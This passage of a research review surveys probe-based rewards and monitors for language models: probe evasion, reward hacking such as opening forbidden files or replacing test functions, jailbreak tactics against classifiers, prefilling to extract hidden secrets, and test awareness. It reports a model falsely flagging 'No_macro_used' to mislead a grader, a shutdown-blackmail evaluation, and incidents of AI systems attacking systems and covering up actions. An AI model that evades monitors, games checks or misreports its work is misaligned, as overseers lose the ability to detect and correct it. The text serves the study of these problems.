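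The average penalty doesn't show what has changed. For a model that lies half the time, the average reading is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

If a probe reads 0.9 on a model's lies and 0.1 on its honest answers, cutting the lies from half of all answers to one in ten lowers the average reading to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The average also falls to 0.18 if the model keeps lying half the time but the reading on its lies drops to 0.26, since 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.18. Researchers call the second change probe evasion, because the reading falls while the unwanted behaviour remains.

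How developers use the reading in training affects whether the model more easily learns to write different text or to produce a lower reading on the same text. They can treat the reading as a number attached to a finished answer, so each update only makes that answer more or less likely. They can also run the gradient through the probe, which adjusts the weights to lower the reading of the same text. Or they can take the reading from a frozen copy of the model, so a given text always gets the same reading and only a different text can lower it.

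### Lie detectors in preference labelling

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a less direct use of a probe. They imagined a developer with many cheap labellers, who prefer lies they don't recognise, and a few expensive labellers, who prefer the truth. The probe serves as a lie detector that flags suspicious answers for the expensive labellers to review, and the developer trains the model on the resulting preferences.

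The dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a logistic regression probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples.

Cundy and Gleave simulated labellers instead of hiring them. The simulated labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. Under the standard formula for reward models, such a labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The same formula gives a 12% chance of preferring a detected lie to the truth, although the paper gives about 5%.

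If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie is worth on average

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t.

This is less than the reward of 1 for a truthful answer whenever t is above one third, so indiscriminate lying should earn less than honesty even against a mediocre detector. In practice, lying earned more because training could favour the lies that the detector missed.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns only from fixed pairs of answers in the dataset.

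| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the lying rate jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. A model trained with DPO doesn't write its own answers during training, so training provides little information about which lies would go undetected.

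The result also depended on a term that keeps the model close to its starting point:

J = R − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β is the weight on the KL penalty in training. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a high β reduced lying to nearly zero, while a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

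A strong KL penalty protects honesty by keeping the trained model close to a reference model that is already fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong KL penalties are practical at the largest scale, since developers of reasoning models use ever smaller ones. They are also unsure how the results would change with more capable models, because detectors tend to be more accurate on them but the reward model may need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses.

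The paper acknowledges the objection that a developer with some expensive labels could train on those and drop the cheap ones. It replies that cheap labellers can still tell a useful honest answer from a useless one. But its dataset doesn't measure usefulness, so the experiment can't show how much the detector adds over ordinary training on the expensive labels. Every lie in the dataset also contradicts a fact in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test answers that people can't check.

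### Goodfire's reward for correcting false claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probe readings directly in the training reward. The researchers work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire rents interpretability tools to AI companies and that a funding round in February 2026 valued it at $1.25 billion.

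The aim was to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. The method has four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer.
2. Another probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma opens a side conversation and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards high scores.

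Prasad and colleagues trained all four probes on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web to check claims. The reward also included Gemma's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic, because there is no reason to expect a probe for good corrections to track either. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

The main result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running after training. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model on its own would make about 90. Writing corrections into the answer prevents another 35, since later sentences no longer build on the mistake, and the corrections themselves resolve about 13, leaving 42. The same monitor and written-in corrections reduced false claims by about 31% in the original model, without reinforcement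 learning.

So only the first 10% would carry over to a production training method, and it seems to be real. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become vaguer, and most benchmark scores barely changed. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, which could make the method look better than it is, so Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand.

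The researchers found no sign of evasion. The reward probes picked equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. In its own summary, *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behaviour was easier than changing representations. But training lasted only 360 steps, and the paper acknowledges that more optimization could change the outcome.

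When the researchers sampled 256 corrections per claim from the untrained Gemma model, using the probes to select among them gave results nearly 15 points better than using Gemma's own verbal ratings. Gemma's activations held information about good corrections that its ratings didn't express. The probes were trained on claims that Gemini could check, so the experiment doesn't show what they would detect on claims that nobody can check.

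### When a penalty gives an honest model

Cundy and Gleave's labels rewarded undetected lies by design. A later FAR.AI paper, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), used a more natural task, in which a model writes code and can earn the reward by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The researchers penalized the model using deception probes, so the study concerns both honesty and reward hacking.

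They sort the outcomes into three kinds: an honest model, a deceptive one whose activations have changed, and a deceptive one whose text no longer triggers the probe. In their runs, activations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without the penalty, and the penalty encouraged only changes in the text. They argue mathematically that policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, should produce this result. If the reading is a number attached to a finished answer, an update changes how likely the answer is but does not directly push the model to change the answer's reading.

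A penalty and a KL term that are both strong enough could keep the model honest, so Taufeeque and colleagues consider deception probes viable training signals for tasks prone to reward hacking. Because the KL term keeps the model close to its starting point, the developer needs a starting model whose behavior is worth preserving, as in the 2025 experiments.

### Reward hacking: a success and a failure

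Two papers from November 2026 test probe penalties on cheating rather than on truthfulness. In the first, another Goodfire paper titled *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, but the model had instructions not to open it. The reward for a solution on attempt n was 0.8 + 0.2/n, so it fell from 1 on the first attempt to 0.84 on the fifth.

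Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then penalized a probe reading M, taken at the token where it was highest, relative to 32 attempts at the same problem:

R = r − λ × (M − average M) / (standard deviation of M)

Here r is the ordinary reward and λ, the penalty weight, is at most 0.4. An attempt whose reading is one standard deviation above average loses up to 0.4, and one with an average reading loses nothing. Lowering every reading by the same amount would not change the penalties. λ shrinks when all the attempts earn similar rewards, which keeps the penalty from dominating.

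The penalty suppressed the forbidden peeking within about ten updates, and by the end the models solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the models had not been trained on these puzzles. The original model opened the file in 30% of games, the model with ordinary training in 99%, and the models trained with the penalty in 0.4% or less. The rate of honest chess solutions rose from 26% to between 48% and 71%, and the best result came from a penalty based on readings from a separate, frozen model.

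Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a much worse result from a plain penalty in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by replacing the function that tests its code. In most of the ten runs with a probe penalty, the model still learned to cheat, and on average it ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

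Accuracy alone doesn't explain the failure. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for training to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe, even where the probe had been more accurate before training.

Their rewards show what unpredictable errors achieve. Working code earned 3.5 in total and code that merely ran earned 0.5, while a flagged answer lost 3. When cheating began to spread, the model could solve about 35% of problems honestly. With a 90% accurate monitor, the expected rewards were

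cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80
honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honesty earns more reward than cheating here, as long as the monitor keeps catching 90% of the cheating. If training reduced that to, say, 30%, the expected reward for cheating would rise to 3.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.60.

### Why the two results differ

| | Fel and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 9 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
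| Honest way to full reward | learn a simple pattern | solve medium and hard programming problems |
| Data behind the probe | the same game, or synthetic coding examples | other datasets |
| Penalty | graded, relative to other attempts | fixed, above a threshold |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 10 |

The most important difference seems to be whether an honest solution was available. In the number game, the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so a model that learned this pattern could earn the full reward without opening the file. In the programming task, the model solved only about 20% of the problems at the start. Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly. Without any monitor, models learned to cheat in all the runs on the hard problems, but in only 60% of the runs on an easier set.

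The probe's training data also matters. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier report on the same programming task and model, used a probe trained on examples from that task. The model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs with a penalty. Wong and colleagues also found that a probe trained on the task suppressed cheating. But when they changed the order of the training data, the activations still shifted relative to the probe, about as much as with the weaker probe. Fel and colleagues succeeded with synthetic examples, so matching data isn't always necessary.

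Model size is a weaker explanation because it can't account for the contrast between the two programming studies, and Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Updating the probe during training doesn't explain the difference either, because both November teams fitted their probes before these runs began.

Choosing a penalty involves a trade-off. In the programming task, models cheated less when the monitor contributed a larger share of the reward (a correlation of −0.65), but drift away from the probe increased somewhat. With the strongest graded penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training, which Wong and colleagues call screening, prevented the drift entirely, but some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

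These results conflict with part of the FAR.AI study. Wong and colleagues found that a plain penalty was enough to shift activations away from the probe, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues attribute such shifts to reinforcement learning in general. The screening runs used reinforcement learning without the penalty and showed no drift, which supports Wong's explanation for the programming task. But the monitor's share of the reward correlated only weakly with the amount of drift, so other causes probably contribute.

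### Penalizing dependence on a concept

Fel and colleagues also tried a penalty on how much the output depends on a concept, which leaves the model free to represent it. A model that screens résumés may recognize an applicant's gender, for example, but its score shouldn't change with it. For an activation z, a concept direction v and an output score s, one version of the penalty is

average of [(∇s · v) × (z · v)]².

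The first factor measures how strongly the score responds to a small step along v, and the second measures how much of the concept the activation contains. The penalty is zero if either factor is zero.

Researchers applied the dependence penalty to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Preference training had made OLMo 3, an open model, more likely to abandon an answer to a factual question when the user objected, although less than 1% of the training pairs looked sycophantic. Removing pairs or changing their rewards reduced sycophancy but also lost the benefits of the training. The dependence penalty kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved the benchmark gains, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

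The same idea could also be applied to the Alignment Research Center's problem. A human simulator depends on what a person would believe, so penalising that dependence might favour the direct translator. But developers would first need to find a direction that represents human belief separately from truth, including on questions where people are wrong and nobody knows it.

### The dispute over training on internals

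Some safety researchers regard any training on activations as "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the programming study, argues against a blanket taboo in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He uses "model internals in training" to cover several practices, including rewards based on probes and steering a model while it trains.

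The main objection is that developers need a test they haven't trained on. If they train only on behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. Once they have trained on the activations too, a clean probe reading may mean only that the problem persists in a form the probe can't detect. A critic in the discussion below Nanda's essay adds that companies tend to keep using a helpful method until somebody proves it harmful, but should first show that a detector they didn't train on still works.

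Nanda replies that all training optimizes some imperfect proxy, and that only experiments can show whether activations are a worse proxy than behaviour. He also thinks a penalty needn't withstand every way around it, because training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward. The penalty only has to make the honest route easier than evading the penalty. The number game fits this argument well, but in the programming task the honest route was so hard that a modest penalty couldn't make it the easier one.

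He worries more about repeatedly refitting a probe during training, since that could eventually remove whatever probes can read. He also questions how much developers stand to lose, because he doesn't yet trust any lie detector.

Fel and colleagues measured part of the loss in the number game. Before training, the original probe classified 98% of calls correctly, averaged over permitted and forbidden calls. Its accuracy fell to 57% when the gradient ran through the probe, and to between 87% and 90% with the other versions of the penalty. A newly fitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the information was still there. They ran these tests on text written by the original model because the trained models rarely opened the file.

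In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 when gradients ran through the probe, whether or not the researchers kept refitting it during training. A reward from a frozen copy preserved the original probe much better, but after long training the answers became useless and still got good readings.

Fitting a new probe afterwards requires fresh labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour. A developer can easily get these when the behaviour is opening a forbidden file. But there are no labels for false reports on questions that nobody can check, so the developer couldn't restore the probe or even find out that it had stopped working. Losing a monitor is therefore more serious for eliciting latent knowledge than the reward-hacking results suggest.

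Like the worst-case standard, the taboo rules out a whole class of methods because of a failure that might happen. FAR.AI, Goodfire, and Nanda and his collaborators have all published research on these methods despite it. The taboo may have discouraged developers from using the results, but nothing developers have published shows that it did.

### Probes or judges that read the text

A penalty based on activations is worthwhile only if simpler checks miss the behaviour. In an experiment in July 2026, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to cheat at arithmetic by copying a number from the prompt. A probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the prompt caught every case. When the researcher changed the task to reward only a disguised version of the cheat, the model never produced that version. The experiment used one small model and one run per setting,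 but it illustrates why probes add little when the cheating is visible in the output.

Opening a forbidden file is also visible in the transcript. Fel and colleagues tried discarding attempts that opened the file, which worked in only one of three runs, but their baselines didn't include a direct penalty for opening it. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on the correct labels eliminated cheating and gave better programming results than training without the loophole.

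Wong and colleagues compared probes with language-model judges on false claims and bad advice, which are harder to detect from the text. In a medical chat task, the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and a plain probe penalty didn't help. After they flagged more answers, used easier cases and switched to screening, agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 22.4 points. An improved judge reduced it by about as much.

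The other task rewarded detailed biographies, which led the model to invent facts. The best judge reduced this by 86.2 points and the best probe by only 9. The probe detected 68% of the invented facts in its training data but about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning. Goodfire's better result on false claims may be partly because it trained its probes on checked claims from the model's own answers. It also rewarded corrections to claims the model had already made, while the biography task rewarded the model for inventing new ones.

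In the programming task, models also learned to exploit weaknesses in every judge that Wong and colleagues tried, though more capable judges were harder to exploit. As models improve, a developer can replace a judge with a stronger one without having to find the new labels that a probe would need.

Engineering is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Nanda expected using activations to be very awkward in large developers' training systems. When a participant in the discussion asked about a reward that needs no gradient through the probe, he conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", and a reply estimated that the work would take a few days at most. Nanda later added that a standard reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on a network's last layer.

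The clearest advantage of probes so far is price. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. But they still needed Gemini to label the data for the probes, and a small reward model trained on the same labels could also score the text cheaply.

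## Probes and activation readers as monitors and audit tools

Probes take little compute to run, so companies have begun using them in products, but as monitors and not as training signals. Google runs them on Gemini, and Anthropic has tested them on its production traffic, in both cases to detect people misusing a model. These probes don't estimate whether the model believes its own answer, so they don't help solve the ELK problem.

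### Google's probe for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained it on activations from a middle layer of the model, using prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless. Much of the difficulty comes from harmless prompts that resemble attacks, because network defenders ask much the same questions as attackers and ordinary coding requests look similar too. The team therefore gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when setting the probe's threshold.

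The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every prompt, which could double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the one it guards. A probe reuses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

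Long prompts were the main obstacle. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short attack inside a long document barely changes the average. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, harmful ones score 4, and the probe raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0. These invented prompts illustrate three ways of combining the scores.

| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average over 10 adjacent tokens |
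|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, with 50 harmful ones in a row | 1.50 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens, with 50 harmful ones in a row | −0.98 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 4 by accident | −1.00 | 4 | −0.5 |

Averaging the token scores misses the attack in the long prompt, and using the highest token score falsely flags the harmless one. The sliding window classifies all three prompts correctly. The team selected a probe that uses ten-token windows and learned weights that let some tokens count more than others. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results, so the team trained on short ones and changed how the probe combined its scores.

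The team also paired the probe with a language model. The probe's classification stands when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the pair had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. One such pairing had a lower test loss than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They also report that their techniques did little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts to get past the monitor.

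### Anthropic's probe for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous defence used separate text classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's reply. It added 23% to the compute used and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking pieces of text, or by having the model use innocent names for chemicals in its reply.

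A classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt is harder to fool in this way. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to such a system, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. That is about half the rate, although 2 is a small number to base a comparison on. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

To bring the cost down, Anthropic rebuilt this classifier on a newer model, which made it about three times cheaper to run, and put a smaller classifier in front to screen all the traffic. The smaller one cost about a third as much per exchange as the rebuilt main classifier and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If one check by the main classifier costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

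1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43,

and screening accounts for 77% of it. A linear probe can do the screening for almost nothing. This alone would cut the average cost to about 0.10, or a quarter of what it was. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 8, so their final system presumably also passes on fewer exchanges. The final system cost less than a fortieth as much as the first classifier that read prompt and reply together, before Anthropic rebuilt it. That first version cost about 50% more than the older system, which had added 23%, so the added computing cost would now be roughly 1%.

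In the final system, a second probe and the text classifier both examine the exchanges that the screen forwards. They pick up partly different signals, so together they can be more robust than either one alone. The quirky-models researchers had expected probes to offer this advantage.

Anthropic measured false alarms in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while the older one had refused 0.38%. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

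### Why monitoring is an easier job

Anthropic's probe is meant to detect harmful conversations, such as one containing correct instructions for making a nerve agent. It doesn't need to detect a false answer about the capital of Australia, even if the model represents the right one. People can judge whether a conversation is harmful by reading it, so they can write attacks, label them and write more when the probe fails on a new kind, which Google's team found necessary for good results across different sorts of prompt. An ELK probe, by contrast, would need labels for questions whose answers nobody knows.

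A monitor can also make mistakes without doing much harm. Anthropic's lightweight screening classifier could flag a tenth of all traffic because the next classifier would clear most of it, and users whose exchanges it wrongly flagged would notice nothing. When a probe supplies the reward in training, its mistakes affect the model's weights unless something else catches them. Developers could send doubtful cases to a better judge during training too, but only if one exists.

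The third advantage is that nothing trains the monitored model to lower the probe's reading. Gemini's weights stay the same whatever the reading is, so its representations don't change in ways that make the probe less accurate, as they did in some of the experiments with probe penalties. Users do try to get past the monitor, sometimes persistently, but they can change only the prompt, and the developer can refit the probe on successful attacks.

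A monitor can influence training even when it isn't part of the reward. A developer who keeps changing the training data until the monitor stops raising alarms is selecting for a low reading, though much more slowly than a reward would. The risk is small for misuse probes because they monitor what users ask for, but it is greater for tools that developers use to audit the model itself.

### Auditing models that keep a secret

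Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of model to compare methods for uncovering a model's secret. One is the model described in the first section, which hid its user's gender. Another plays a word game in which it gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never writes it, and the word doesn't appear in its training data or prompt. The third, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but refuses to reveal or decode it.

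The auditor was a smaller language model. It received the type of secret to look for and the output of one technique, then guessed the secret. It had one guess at the word, five guesses at the encoded instruction and a choice of two options for the gender. A technique therefore scored well if it helped an auditor that couldn't have worked out much on its own.

Prefilling, the best technique in all three settings, needed no access to activations. The auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. A trained refusal normally starts with the first words of the reply, which the auditor has already written. A related technique that also did very well has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, on the theory that training taught it to withhold the secret only when writing as the assistant.

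Techniques that read activations helped the auditor too, but less. One of them, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer into a next word, which gives a list of words the model is close to producing. Another looks for telling features in a sparse autoencoder and ranks each feature f by

score(f) = average activation of f × ln(1 / d),

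where d is how often the feature is active in general. A feature with an average activation of 5 that is active half the time scores 3.5. One with an activation of only 2 scores 13.8 if it is active once in a thousand tokens, so the ranking favours what is unusual about this conversation.

Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred narrow examples can leave an artificial trace of them in its activations, which would make activation methods look better than they are. To avoid this, Cywiński and colleagues mixed at least ten times as many unrelated conversations into the training data.

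Prefilling probably worked so well because a short fine-tuning run had taught the models to deny their secret when asked, but not to keep hiding it when their answer was started for them. A model that concealed something more consistently might complete "My secret is:" with a made-up answer, and an auditor who didn't know the real one couldn't tell. Even so, prefilling is a baseline that activation readers need to beat, because a developer can try it in minutes.

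### Natural language autoencoders

Guessing a secret word is easier when the auditor knows there is one. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which the first section introduced briefly, are meant for audits in which nobody yet knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the full method. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. Training lowers the average squared distance between the two:

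loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activation h from its description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstructor's prediction from that description. Descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction therefore become more likely. Neither part of the training requires anyone to label data or judge whether a description is right.

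The researchers report success as the share of variation explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic says the descriptions are uninformative and the rebuilt activations are inaccurate at first, but both improve with training.

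This process couldn't start from plain copies of the model because the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. So the team first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4 and gave the descriptions their readable style.

The verbalizer is the closest thing in current practice to the reporter described in 2021, since it turns a model's internal state into ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues feared that a reporter graded by people could get more reward by repeating the graders' mistakes. No person grades the verbalizer, which is a large advantage, but its reward doesn't favour truth either. An activation can represent what the model takes to be true alongside what the user believes or what a grader wants, and a good description would include all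 of these without necessarily distinguishing them.

During the pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions surfaced a case of misreporting. The model had been told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a line setting "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions indicated that the model was reasoning about how a grader would judge the work and treated the line as a way to mislead that grader, though none of this reasoning appeared in what it wrote.

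### Test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than it would with real users. Developers mostly detect this recognition when the model writes that it suspects a test. To look for suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't write down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description referred to being tested. The researchers counted a response as showing test awareness if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of them also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the judging model agreed with them 97% of the time.

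By this measure, Claude showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in writing. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

One evaluation tests whether Claude will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one published example, Claude decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but the method's description of a token from the same response included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the responses to this evaluation, however, the method found less awareness of being tested than Claude had expressed in writing. It sampled only fifty tokens from a response that runs to thousands, and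 it often missed the suspicion even when describing tokens right next to where Claude had written it.

### What checks the descriptions

The autoencoders' descriptions include some false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims of this kind are easy to check against the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to study which claims are reliable. General themes were right more often than names and quotations. A claim that came up at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that came up once. Deleting a true claim from a description also damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to test individual claims.

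These results concern claims about the input, but ELK needs claims about what the model believes, and nobody has known answers to check those against. The team therefore changed the situation in ways that ought to change the belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They had a model rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, turning a chemistry examination question, for instance, into a message from someone puzzling over a lab result. Measured awareness of being tested was the same or lower on all eleven, although some of the differences were within the noise. Steering Claude's activations towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. The measure therefore moves in the right direction, but its size means little. A reading of 20% does not imply that the model thinks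 it has a one-in-five chance of being in a test.

Editing a description gives a more direct check. In one experiment, the user asked Claude for an odd number while the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. Claude then chose odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect. The description had evidently captured something the model was using. A similar edit meant to change a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

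Independent tools can confirm a finding. In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the point where it gave the answer, so the team concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, also found the early calculation.

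The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, a weakness shared by a winning entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

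The most demanding test was a complete audit, in which an AI agent had to find the root cause of a model's odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had read about supposed biases of reward models in documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Other Anthropic researchers had trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Agents with the autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably made possible. The autoencoder's training text contained none of the fictional documents. The researchers interpret this result as eliciting the model's latent knowledge.

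The autoencoder audit succeeded on a problem close to eliciting latent knowledge, but the result depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder trained near the middle of the network included the concept of reward-model biases, while the output of one trained two-thirds of the way through included individual biases but not the concept. Auditors of an unknown model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search just the pretraining documents, they found the fictional study quickly and the autoencoder added nothing.

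### Asking an activation a question

A verbalizer describes whatever helps reconstruct the activation, which may not include what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it is aware of being tested. Researchers train the oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know, usually because an instruction in the prompt determined them. Like a truth probe trained on labelled data, it therefore depends on generalizing from known cases to unknown ones.

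Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizer into oracles with a modest amount of such training. Rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also made up confident answers, which were harder to spot than a verbalizer's because an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle could plausibly answer "yes" without reading anything useful from the activation. An unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence. The researchers note that asking the model itself might also reveal test awareness, but only if it answers honestly.

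### Less readable reasoning and more demand for internal readings

Most developers of current models have had an easier way to learn what a model is doing, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and a person or another model can read it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of lie detectors, only the detector that read this reasoning still worked well on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Activation readers add little as long as the written reasoning is informative.

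Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI has reported the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra to be less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens inside the network, people who read only the text will catch fewer problems. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

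His team accordingly changed its focus over the past year. It used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks compute, and now favors research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This was partly a response to incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted, and its written reasoning may not show this.

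This counts against the simplest version of the low-demand explanation. By the end of 2026, at least one leading developer wanted information that its models held but didn't report, and was reorganising research to get it. But the demand is for monitoring and investigation, which may make training on the same readings less attractive. If written reasoning becomes less reliable, activation readings will be one of the few independent checks left, and rewarding a model for good readings could make those readings unreliable too.

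*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals, chiefly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo will send a team of six for four months. Among other claims, the team will assess whether people could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards.

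## Training models to report honestly in words

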